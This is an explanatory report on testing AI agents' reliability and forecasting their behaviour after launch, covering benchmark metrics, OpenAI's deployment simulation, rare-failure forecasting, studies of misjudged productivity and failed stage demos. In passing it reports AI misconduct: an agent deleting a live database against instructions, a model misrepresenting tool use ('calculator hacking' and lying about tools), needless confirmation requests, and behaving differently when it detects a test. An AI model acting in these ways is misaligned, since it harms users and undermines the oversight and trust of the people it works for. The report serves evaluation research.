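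The way the score is built explains part of this. Two of the three robustness metrics, which together make up two ninths of the overall score, were already close to their maximum for most models and could rise very little. Outcome consistency was low and could have risen much more, so the finding is more convincing for consistency than for the combined score. τ-bench also has only 26 tasks, so a measured accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points as an estimate of accuracy on similar tasks, and small differences between models may be due to chance.

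Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan gave a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency in *New Paper*, their blog post on the first version of the paper. Readers later found a mistake in how an early version calculated that metric, so those numbers shouldn't serve as a standard for a new model.

### Confidence as a warning

A developer might accept an unsteady agent if it hands difficult cases to a person. The agent then has to give lower confidence ratings to the tasks it gets wrong, and calibration alone doesn't ensure this. If the ticket assistant reports 70% confidence in every booking and 70% are correct, it is perfectly calibrated, but an employee can't use its ratings to decide which bookings to check. Discrimination measures how well the ratings separate successes from failures. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure,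 so random ratings score 0.5.

The Princeton team calculates the Brier score as 1 minus the average squared difference between the reported confidence and the result, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. The assistant that always reports 70% scores 0.79. If it instead reported 95% for the correct bookings and 30% for the wrong ones, it would score 0.97.

Calibration improved in recent models, most clearly in Anthropic's Claude family, but discrimination improved less evenly. The researchers also tested whether accuracy rises when an agent skips the tasks it is least confident about. For most models on τ-bench, this worked no better than skipping at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. A launch team therefore can't assume that an instruction such as "ask an employee if you are unsure" will catch the failures.

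Wrong answer keys can distort these results. If an agent confidently gives a correct answer but the benchmark marks it wrong, the agent looks overconfident. Predictability improved for almost every model when the team removed the faulty τ-bench tasks. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the researchers warned the US standards agency that such errors can distort reliability metrics more than they distort accuracy.

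### Violations and their severity

The safety metrics cover harm an agent does while attempting a legitimate task. On τ-bench, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, and newer models broke fewer rules overall. The researchers define risk as the probability of a violation times its average severity. They leave safety out of the overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have an excellent average.

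The severity scale is lenient. The team's instructions to GPT-4o describe the exposure of personal data as a high-severity error, worth 6 to 8 points out of 10, but the metric counts scores above 5.5 and up to 8 as medium, with half the weight of the worst errors. A developer whose product handles passports might reasonably give such an error much more weight.

### Variation from the server

Even at temperature zero, the way a server batches requests can change a model's answer. Many programmers had blamed the unpredictable order in which a chip finishes parallel calculations. Thinking Machines tested this by multiplying the same two grids of numbers on a graphics chip 1,000 times, and got exactly the same result each time. The chip's results were repeatable as long as its workload stayed the same. Services that run on other kinds of processor have the same problem because their load varies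 too (Thinking Machines, quoted in Willison, 2025).

The remedy is to replace the affected calculations with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. *The Unseen Variable*, a second-hand account of the work, describes a test in which the team gave a large Qwen model the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero. The ordinary setup produced 80 different texts, while the modified one produced the same text every time. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building the method into SGLang, a program for running models on servers.

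A developer who controls the server could use this to make a scripted demonstration much more repeatable. With the same prompt, settings and tool results, the model would produce the same text as in rehearsal, including any mistakes. This would not make rehearsals better evidence of how the model responds to other prompts.

We also can't tell from the 80 texts how often numerical variation turns a success into a failure, since two of them may differ by a single word. The five-run test counts successes and failures but doesn't isolate the effect of numerical variation, because the agents on GAIA searched a web that can change between runs, and the reasoning models may still have been sampling.

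### Rephrased requests

To test rephrasing, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five versions of each instruction in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and missing words. They divided the accuracy on these versions by the accuracy on the originals, so an agent that falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75. Most of the leading models lost little on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. A misread request at an airline desk can lead to only a few possible actions, whereas on the open web it can lead the agent to search for something else entirely.

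Some of the rephrased questions may have changed the task. One original question is about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, but a published rephrasing is about the population of Paris, so the agent has less reasoning to do. Other rephrasings could have dropped a necessary detail, so a team that copies this test should have people check the wording.

The ratio can also hide instability. If rephrasing makes ten tasks fail and ten others succeed, accuracy doesn't change and the agent gets a perfect score, even though the results changed on twenty tasks. A launch team should compare the results task by task.

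### Tool faults

Agents coped much better with technical faults than with rephrasing, which surprised the researchers. The test introduced faults into 20% of the agents' tool calls. Three in ten were timeouts, and most of the others were server errors, limits on the number of requests, or lost connections. A few calls returned incomplete or unreadable data. A robust agent would try again or find another source, while a brittle one might conclude from the error that there are no trains.

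But the test was milder than the 20% fault rate suggests. In the team's published pseudocode, the harness (the software around the model) retries each interrupted call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. About 10% of faults (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) remain after all three retries, so the agent sees a fault in about 2% of its calls. If a task takes ten calls, the agent would see no faults in about 81% of attempts, so an agent that gave up at every error would still score about 0.81. High scores on this test are therefore weak evidence that an agent can handle a real outage.

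The harness can also affect the reliability of a finished product. Pan and colleagues cite experiments by Tan and colleagues (2026) that injected faults into the web traffic between an agent and its services. Reliability depended on the software around the agent as well as on the model. A team that changes how its product retries failed calls should therefore repeat the fault tests, even if the model stays the same.

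### Long conversations

The five-run test starts each task afresh, so it can't show whether an agent gets worse over a long session. Rabanser and colleagues leave this for future work, but they describe a public example. After Microsoft released a preview of its Bing chatbot in 2023, users reported that its persona drifted and sometimes turned hostile during long conversations. Microsoft responded by limiting their length.

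One way to study the problem is survival analysis, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live after a treatment. Each conversation takes the place of a patient, and the model's first inconsistent answer takes the place of death. The central quantity is the hazard, the chance that the failure comes on the next turn if it hasn't come yet. With a constant hazard of 2% per turn, 90% of conversations get through five turns without a failure, but only 36% get through fifty. A team that rehearses five-turn conversations would probably be too optimistic about fifty-turn ones, even if the model were no more likely to fail on later turns.

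The hazard can change during a conversation. Pan and colleagues cite a survival analysis by Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) of conversations in which testers pressured the model. An abrupt change of meaning from one turn to the next sharply raised the hazard, and the statistical models could give a warning before the first inconsistent answer. Ordinary users apply less pressure than these testers did, so the failure rates may not be the same for them, but a team could still test what happens when a customer suddenly changes the subject.

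### Objections to the Princeton findings

Benchmark tasks differ from real products, and the two benchmarks used here cover only a small part of what agents do. The team also used only one harness for each, and another might have given quite different results. Rabanser and colleagues accept these limits and advise companies to build tests from their own tasks and data. They also argue that their metrics would have given warning of real failures, such as when Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database against instructions. But they matched metrics to incidents afterwards and didn't test the products involved, so it is uncertain whether a launch team would have caught these failures in advance.

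Variety can also be desirable. A writing assistant that produces the same story every time would be a poor one, and an agent that tries different routes may get around an obstacle that would stop a more rigid agent. The researchers reply that developers can drop or reweight any metric that conflicts with their product's purpose. Outcome consistency also conflicts less with variety than the other consistency metrics do, because it compares successes and failures. A writing assistant could produce a different story each time and still score 1, as long as every story met the brief.

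Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs its own measurement because current agents are nowhere near perfect on realistic tasks. High accuracy does guarantee some consistency. An agent with 90% accuracy can't have a true outcome consistency below 0.64, at 99% the minimum is 0.96, and an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent. But in their blog post, they estimate that an agent working alone where the stakes are high would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stopped being a separate concern. They accept that less accuracy may be enough when a person reviews the work.

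Newer models may also have closed the gap. The first version of the study covered 14 models released up to late 2025. The later version added models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and reached the same overall conclusion, though with a better verdict on calibration. It was by the same team, so it isn't an independent replication, and it didn't include GPT-6 Astra. The researchers concede that agents would be fully reliable in about three years if the early trend continued in a straight line, but they don't expect it to, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

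### What remains unsettled in measurement

Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues don't claim to measure this, because nobody has settled what counts as a failure for an AI agent or which conditions it should be able to handle. Pan and colleagues would count a correct answer reached through unsound reasoning as a failure, and would count an agent as successful if it recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and asks a person for help. A benchmark that marks only final answers would usually score both cases the other way round.

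Even with an agreed definition of failure, the number of failures means little without a measure of use. Pan and colleagues studied records of driverless cars tested on Californian roads from December 2017 to November 2019, counting disengagements, or times when a car left autonomous mode. Waymo had 224 and Zoox had 58, but Zoox had driven so much less that its rate per mile was about seven times as high. Developers of AI agents could calculate similar rates per hour of work or per tool call, but they rarely publish the records that others would need to do the same.

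Failures also come in clusters, which makes trends look more certain than they are. Waymo's disengagements per mile seemed to fall by about 2% a month. But the monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would, and after Pan and colleagues allowed for this, they could no longer distinguish the trend from no change. The improvements at two other companies, Cruise and Pony AI, were still detectable after the same correction. A launch team that sees fewer failures in the latest month of a preview should check for clustering before it concludes that its repairs worked.

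Pan and colleagues cite work showing that the ranking of agents also changes with the sample of tasks, their difficulty and the judge that marks them. Most of the recent studies of repeated runs and tool faults are preprints, and they use simulated tasks or faults that the researchers invented. Pan and colleagues conclude that such studies can identify how agents fail but can't yet support estimates of how often they will fail in real use. They also recommend recording each change to the model, the prompt or a tool and retesting whatever it affects, because earlier results may no longer apply.

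## Studies of whether behaviour after launch can be predicted

A developer can write down an estimate of how often a system will misbehave in real use before launch, then test it by counting the same misbehaviour afterwards. OpenAI did this with deployment simulation, its method of replaying recent conversations with a candidate model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) report how accurate the estimates were in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They work for OpenAI, so the company is assessing its own method, but the paper includes several results that count against it.

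### How deployment simulation works

Suppose a company wants to replace its ticket assistant with a new version. To simulate the launch, it would take five steps:

1. It picks customer messages at random from recent conversations with the old version. It keeps each conversation up to that message and discards the rest.
2. The new version writes the next reply, in software that resembles the real product as closely as possible.
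3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't on the company's list yet.
4. The company adds any new kinds to the list and writes fixed instructions for a grader, which is another model that labels the replies. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast for that misbehaviour.
5. After launch, the same grader labels real conversations with the new version, and the company compares the two rates.

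The simulation stops after one reply, so it can't show how a customer would react to the new version's answer or what the assistant would do next. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, though they call those experiments preliminary.

Using the same grader before and after launch makes the comparison fair, but it also hides the grader's mistakes. If the grader misses half of all false claims both times, the forecast can match the later count perfectly while both are half the true rate. Some of OpenAI's labels also depend on the model's written reasoning. For example, a reply counts as a "fabricated fact" only if the reasoning indicates that the model knew the information was untrue. A model whose reasoning is harder to read could therefore get a better score without behaving better.

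The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 of them came from GPT-5.4. The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, from sexual content and harassment to lying about the results of a tool. They included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded business accounts, third-party software built on the models and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts may be less accurate for those uses.

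### Which misbehaviours would become more common

The researchers first asked whether the simulation could predict whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common with the new model. They compared it with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real user messages that had made earlier models misbehave. The comparison covered nine categories of disallowed content over three launches, or 27 cases.

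In 13 of those cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). Across all the tracked categories, the simulation was right for 84% of changes that large. The gap narrowed when smaller changes were included, with the simulation right in 20 of the 27 comparable cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

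Thirteen cases is a small sample, and much of the difference between the two methods comes from one category, extremism. The difficult prompts produced no extremist content from any of the models, so they predicted no change in extremism at any of the three launches, and all three predictions were counted as wrong. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the difficult prompts seven times. The failure on extremism is still a weakness of the difficult prompts, because a test that every model passes can't show which model is worse. The key points in The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* include the 92% figure but omit that it applies only to larger changes.

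### Whether the forecasts beat an assumption of no change

Predicting the actual rate is harder. OpenAI's median error was a factor of 1.5. In OpenAI's example, if a misbehaviour happens 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale. But some misbehaviours are hundreds of times as common as others, so even a crude method that identifies the common ones would get a high correlation.

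A simple alternative is to assume that the new model will misbehave at the same rate as the old one. The table compares both methods with what happened after GPT-5.4 launched, for six categories chosen to include good and bad forecasts. The numbers are cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
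| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation's forecast was much better than the old rate in the first three rows and worse in the last three. It was better in 11 of the 20 categories. The researchers had registered a test of the average in advance so that they couldn't choose a more favourable one later. On that test, the simulation did not beat the assumption of no change (p = 0.66).

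The score in that test measures how surprising the real count is under each forecast. If a forecast gives a misbehaviour the probability p and it then occurs in K of N replies, the score is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N,

and lower is better. This gives more weight to common misbehaviours. The forecast for extremism was 3.5 times too low and the one for fabricated facts only 2.5 times too low, but the second error added about forty times as much to the score. The overall result therefore depends on a few categories, and without fabricated facts the simulation would have had the better average.

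Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better on misbehaviours whose rate changed a lot. It predicted better than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. The categories that changed a lot are the ones a developer most needs to know about. The comparison somewhat favours the simulation, though, because it selects the cases where assuming no change is most wrong, and nobody can identify those cases before launch.

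A developer would have to act on the changes the simulation predicts. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's real rates by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories, and the direction of the change was right in five of them. The researchers predicted direction better when they compared simulated rates for both models, because any error that affects both equally cancels out. A team that uses the method should therefore replay the conversations with the old version as well as the new one.

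### The error on calculator hacking

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had searched the web. A user might trust the answer more because it seems to come from a source. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the forecast implied a fall of about 85%, but the rate roughly tripled.

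To find the cause, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 after its launch. This splits the error of a forecast into two parts:

forecast / real rate = (rate on old conversations / rate on new conversations) × (rate on new conversations / real rate).

The first two rates are simulated. The first part of the error comes from people saying different things to the new model than they said to the old one. The second comes from differences between the simulation's software and the real product. The two parts can cancel out. If old conversations make a misbehaviour look twice as common and the software makes it look half as common, the forecast is exactly right by luck.

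The simulation software caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. If the simulation had matched the product perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference in how the simulation and the product drew text from the model, and say they have since fixed it. Only forecasts for later launches can show how much the fix helped.

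The age of the conversations also matters. For a typical category, the rate varied more while one model was in use than it changed from one model to the next. Some of this variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the product. The researchers had used conversations from a long period to get a broad sample, but now think the most recent ones might have worked better.

### When the researchers fixed their forecasts

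OpenAI's announcement describes the GPT-5.4 predictions as preregistered, but according to the paper, some were registered after the model's release. The researchers registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model came out. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. These were still blind to the results, because the researchers first looked at the real rates the next day.

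The change affected the results. The March forecasts didn't clearly beat either the old rates (p = 0.64) or the difficult prompts (p = 0.13). The April forecasts clearly beat the difficult prompts (p = 0.006) but not the old rates (p = 0.20). The researchers then found two mistakes in the figures they had used for the comparison. Correcting them made the simulation look worse, with p-values of 0.66 against the old rates and 0.047 against the difficult prompts. The researchers don't treat the result against the difficult prompts as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the results. The March forecasts, the only ones OpenAI finalized before the launch, have the weakest evidence of improvement over the difficult prompts.

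### Misbehaviour too rare for the simulation

OpenAI says the simulation can't be expected to measure misbehaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At exactly that rate, a sample of 200,000 replies would contain one case on average, but would have a 37% chance of containing none. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

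Discovering a new kind of misbehaviour takes more cases than counting a known one. The researchers assumed that their audit would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times. In about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4, a kind that occurs once in 35,000 replies would appear about 20 times on average and would almost certainly pass that threshold. The audit found nothing new, which is evidence against new misbehaviour at that rate (0.003%) or above. This conclusion depends on the assumption about the audit, which only one real case supports. When the researchers retrospectively simulated the launch of GPT-5.1, the audit found calculator hacking, and they say it would have done so before release. But calculator hacking was fairly common, so this case is little evidence of how well the audit finds rarer kinds of misbehaviour.

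### Whether the model recognises the test

A model may behave better if it recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness), which would make it look safer before launch than it is afterwards. Simulation should reduce this problem because it uses real customers' conversations instead of invented scenarios.

Williams and colleagues gave separate copies of GPT-5.2 a complete record of a conversation or task and asked whether it came from a test. The copies labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real use and 5.1% of those from simulation. Many tests were recognisable from obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to produce a file called "solution.py". Some of the real conversations mislabelled as tests came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

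These copies were told to look for signs of a test, unlike a model in ordinary use. The researchers therefore also checked how often GPT-5.2 mentioned a test of its alignment in its own reasoning. It did so in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in two groups of alignment tests, but in only 0.018% of real conversations. A broader measure, "metagaming", counts any reasoning about how someone is overseeing the model. Such reasoning appeared in 62% to 76% of runs in those tests and in 0.12% of real conversations. On all three measures, the simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real one.

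For these measurements, GPT-5.2 replayed its own earlier conversations. In a real forecast, the candidate continues a conversation in which an older model wrote the previous replies, and it might detect that the style isn't its own. The GPT-5.4 forecasts provide some reassurance, because when GPT-5.4 replayed GPT-5.2's conversations, references to an evaluation appeared in its reasoning 2.7 times per 100,000 replies, close to the rate of 2.2 in real use after launch.

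Evaluation awareness probably doesn't explain why the simulation predicted behaviour after launch better than the difficult prompts did. OpenAI took those prompts from real conversations too, so they should also look natural to the model. Unlike the simulation, however, they include only cases that once caused trouble, and a new model may cause trouble in other cases.

### Agents that use tools

The ticket assistant can't safely replay a booking with the real payment system, since it might buy a second ticket. OpenAI faced the same problem with its coding agents, which change files and contact other services, so it used another model to simulate the result of each action. The simulator could use the original conversation, the code as it was at the time, and a database of past tool results, and it had read-only access to some live services.

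The researchers tested this on about 120,000 sessions from OpenAI's own staff. They showed a model one real and one simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. Without the extra information, the model picked the simulated version only 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the figure was 49.5%, where 50% is chance. GPT-5.4 also misbehaved about as often in simulated sessions as in real ones. These results make the method look promising for agents, but they come from a model already in use. A new model may take actions that the old one never tried, and the record of the original session is then less help to the simulator.

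### A first launch has nothing to replay

OpenAI could forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour because it had conversations from the millions of people already using GPT-5.2. A company about to launch its first ticket assistant has no such conversations, and no earlier launches from which to estimate how large its forecasting errors tend to be.

A company could replay conversations from a related product. For example, if its customers already book tickets by chatting with staff, those chats would show which journeys they ask for. But people may write differently to a machine, and the staff's replies would differ from the assistant's. Public collections of chats with other AI systems are another substitute, though OpenAI's forecasts were less accurate with these than with its own recent data.

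A limited preview is probably the better source of test conversations. If 200 customers have five conversations each, the company gets 1,000 real conversations that it can replay with every later version. It should choose customers who resemble those it expects after the full launch. If none of the 1,000 conversations contains a serious mistake, the company can rule out only serious-mistake rates above about 0.3%, so it would still know little about rarer failures.

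An established developer can face the same problem. If it lets an existing assistant issue refunds for the first time, it has no old conversations in which the assistant could do so. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show how well the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do. New abilities are often the reason for a launch, so the method may work least well for the features the developer most wants to show.

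### Extrapolating from a small test

A failure that never appears in 1,000 preview conversations may still appear in a million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures from tests in which none occurred.

Their method uses the fact that a model can respond differently each time to the same request. One customer's wording might make the ticket assistant pay twice in one run out of 10,000, and another's in one run out of a million. Running each request once would probably reveal neither. The researchers estimate this probability for every request in the test, then use the highest estimates to calculate how much higher the top probability is likely to be in a larger collection of requests.

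They found that these extreme probabilities tend to follow a pattern. Let Q(n) be the level of risk that only one request in n exceeds. Then, for large n,

−ln Q(n) ≈ C × n⁻ᵇ,

where C and b are constants that they fit to the ten riskiest requests in the test. Suppose one request in 100 has a failure probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or by a third. If it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase in requests, it will be about 2.7 for one request in 10,000 and 1.8 for one in 100,000. The company should therefore expect that among 100,000 customers, someone will make a request that fails about one time in 60, even though the riskiest request in its test failed only one time in 10,000.

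Jones and colleagues tested whether behaviour after launch can be predicted, using Claude models from 2024. They had another model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used a small sample of the requests as the test and a much larger one as the launch. When they used 900 requests to forecast the probability for the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close.

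A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% could then mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. Still, a developer relying on the test alone would see no failures and might expect none after launch. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the requests. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a system look ready when it isn't.

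Small risks can also add up over many requests. If 100,000 requests each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

Like deployment simulation, the method assumes that people will make the same kinds of request after launch as in the test, but someone who wants to misuse a model will learn from each refusal and try something else. The researchers suggest building the test from requests made in earlier use or a small beta test, which would help predict requests from ordinary customers more than those from determined attackers. The experiments covered at most 500,000 requests, whereas Jones and colleagues say that deployed models handle billions every day. They think that their forecasts would extend to that scale, but checking this directly would be extremely expensive.

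Cost is also a problem for smaller developers. In most of the experiments, the researchers calculated the probability that the model would write one particular sentence, which software can do without producing any text. A ticket assistant can go wrong in too many ways to calculate the probability of each, so its developer would have to run each request many times instead. Running 1,000 requests 100 times each takes 100,000 runs, and a request with a failure probability far below 1% would still usually show no failures. In a smaller experiment that did use repeated runs, forecasts of whether any request would succeed in more than half of its runs were correct 75% of the time.

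### How people generalise from a few answers

Most people who judge an AI system try it on a few requests and form an impression of what else it can do, without calculating anything. OpenAI's staff do this in spot checks. Such impressions can be right. In 2025, testers had doubts about an update, but OpenAI overruled them, and the update turned out to flatter users. Impressions can also make people too confident.

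In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people's expectations of a language model change after they see one of its answers. Participants in an online survey estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and were asked whether they wanted to change their estimate. The team collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, from arithmetic to law and moral philosophy.

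For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. They were more likely to change it after a wrong answer than after a right one, and their reactions depended on how related and how difficult the two questions seemed. People doubted the model on harder questions after it got an easy one wrong, but they inferred little about a hard question from a correct answer to an easy one.

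Someone who can work out an economic quantity can usually do basic arithmetic, so it is sensible to infer one skill from the other when judging a person. Llama-2 70B, one of the models in the study, answered a question about an economic quantity correctly but got a basic arithmetic question wrong. It also kept track of players swapping positions in one football puzzle but failed on an almost identical one. A visitor who sees the ticket assistant plan a journey through four countries may likewise assume, without checking, that it can handle a simple return ticket.

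A more capable system can do worse in practice if its abilities lead people to trust it with tasks it can't do. Suppose one assistant can book only single tickets. Customers quickly realise this and use it only for those, so it never fails. A second assistant can also book complicated tours, but not returns. Customers who have seen it plan a tour will trust it with returns as well, so it will make more mistakes overall.

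Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight models. They trained a program on their survey data to predict people's expectations, then compared its predictions with the models' answers. When right and wrong answers mattered equally, expectations matched GPT-4 best, with a score of 0.569 out of 1. When wrong answers mattered so much more than right ones that people would use a model only if they were at least 99% confident in it, GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379, but the best was only 0.392. Because that gap is so small, the evidence that larger models cause false confidence is weaker than the change in ranking suggests.

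The survey's conditions were also very different from those of a launch decision. Its participants were members of the public who judged unnamed models from a single answer, and those models are now several generations old. A developer knows its own system much better and sees many more of its answers. However, someone who watches a short public demonstration is in almost the same position as the participants.

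### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Longer experience doesn't necessarily correct a false impression. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they had contributed to for five years on average, and estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task.

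The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. The sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown would mean the programmers were wrong to think AI had saved them time.

The programmers' forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the real times, with or without AI, so they weren't bad at estimating time in general. They misjudged the difference AI made, which is harder to observe because nobody can do the same task for the first time both with and without AI. Some programmers also said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken this for taking less time. A team that watches its own system perform has a similar problem if it has nothing to compare the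 performance with.

Becker and colleagues also asked 54 machine learning experts, some from leading AI companies, to predict the result, and offered them money for accuracy. On average, the experts expected AI to shorten the work by 38%. They knew how such systems are built and had read a description of the experiment, but they made a larger error than the programmers who did the work.

Later evidence has changed the estimate of AI's effect on programmers' speed. METR began a new experiment in August 2025 with better tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the original group. In February, METR (2026) reported that the returning programmers now took an estimated 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less. Neither result clearly differs from zero, since the confidence intervals run from 38% less to 9% more time for the returning programmers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

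METR considers even these estimates unreliable and thinks the true gain is probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back tasks for the same reason. The experiment therefore missed many tasks on which AI would have helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put some people off.

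The new results make it unsafe to say that AI slows experienced programmers down today, but they don't show that the first group judged correctly in 2025 or that programmers judge any better now. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis, suggests that programmers' expectations are at least somewhat informative. It estimates that AI made the work 6% faster overall but 12% faster on tasks for which the programmers had predicted a large gain. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked how much more value they produce with AI, since people may also use AI for tasks that they wouldn't otherwise have attempted. The answers are the workers' own estimates, with no separate measurement to check them against.

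All the programmers in METR's experiments were using AI tools that other people had built, and the participants in Vafa and colleagues' survey hadn't developed the models they were asked about either. None of these studies had a team judge its own system before launch and then compared that judgement with what happened. OpenAI's forecasts come closest, but they test a counting procedure rather than the opinion of the people who decide. A team could easily run the missing study on itself. Everyone involved in the decision would write down how often they expected the system to fail during a preview, then compare their estimates with the real rate afterwards.

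## Public demonstrations that failed or misled

When a system fails in a public demonstration that its team expected to go well, outsiders learn something about what the team had not tested. Other demonstrations have gone smoothly and still misled people, usually because the developer knew something about them that the audience didn't. More rehearsal would not have helped, because these demonstrations already looked the way the developer wanted.

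### A request that got no answer

OpenAI introduced Dots, agents intended to work continuously in the background, at its DevDay conference in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. They run on GPT-6 Astra. Holly Li, from the product team, phoned her agent and asked it for an update on the previous night's user testing. *New OpenAI Product Fails Spectacularly During Live On-Stage Demo* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the agent replied "Checking that now" and then went silent for about ten seconds. When Li asked how it was going, it replied that it was "still checking", and she joked that it was having a slow morning.

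Neither Landymore nor The American Bazaar's *OpenAI's new AI agent has a 'slow morning'* (2026) gives a technical explanation from OpenAI. The delay could have arisen in many places, because each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser and can connect to up to 4,000 applications. The model may have reasoned for too long, an application may have been slow to return the test results, or the voice software may have lost a finished answer, so the failure is weak evidence about GPT-6 Astra itself.

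It may not have counted as a failure in an offline evaluation. If the agent found the right results after a minute, it would pass a test that marks only the final answer. Someone who had left it to work overnight wouldn't mind that wait, but ten seconds of silence is too long on a phone call.

The team could have caught this by timing complete requests with the same accounts and connections as on stage, and checking the slowest answers as well as the average. If the ticket assistant answers nine requests in two seconds each and the tenth in forty, its average is under six seconds, but one presenter in ten will wait forty seconds for an answer. The team could also have decided in advance what the agent should do when a tool is late, such as reporting the part it has already found.

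### Too many glasses in the building

Two demonstrations failed at Meta's Connect event in September 2025. In the first, the chef Jack Mancuso wore Meta's smart glasses with Live AI, a feature that lets an assistant see continuously through the camera. He asked what to do first to make a steak sauce, and the assistant kept telling him he had already combined the base ingredients. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, blamed the Wi-Fi.

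UploadVR's *Meta Explains Why Its Connect Live Demos Failed On-Stage* (2025) reports that Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, later gave a different cause. When Mancuso said "Hey Meta, start Live AI", the venue's speakers broadcast his words and started Live AI on every pair of Ray-Ban Meta glasses in the building. Meta had diverted Live AI traffic to a development server to keep the demonstration separate from ordinary use, but the diversion applied to everyone on the building's Wi-Fi access points. The requests from all those glasses overloaded the server.

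Bosworth explained in TechRadar's *'We DDoS'd ourselves'* (2025) that the rehearsal had gone well because far fewer glasses were in the building. (A DDoS is an attack that floods a server with traffic.) The rehearsal therefore did not test how the audience would affect the chef's part of the demonstration. A load test with as many active glasses as the team expected on the day would probably have exposed the problem. The team could also have let only the chef's glasses use the server. As a more lasting remedy, UploadVR suggests making the glasses respond only to their owner's voice.

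Bosworth's account explains why the server was overloaded, but UploadVR points out that it doesn't explain why the assistant kept repeating the same wrong answer. The server might have returned stored answers from a rehearsal, Meta might have partly faked the demonstration, or the model might have misinterpreted the scene. Meta could investigate by playing a recording of the chef's request to the same model several times on an otherwise idle server. If the model gave the same wrong answer, the overload would be a poor explanation for it. If it gave sensible advice, the cause would more likely be the server or stored answers.

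### A bug that a hundred tests missed

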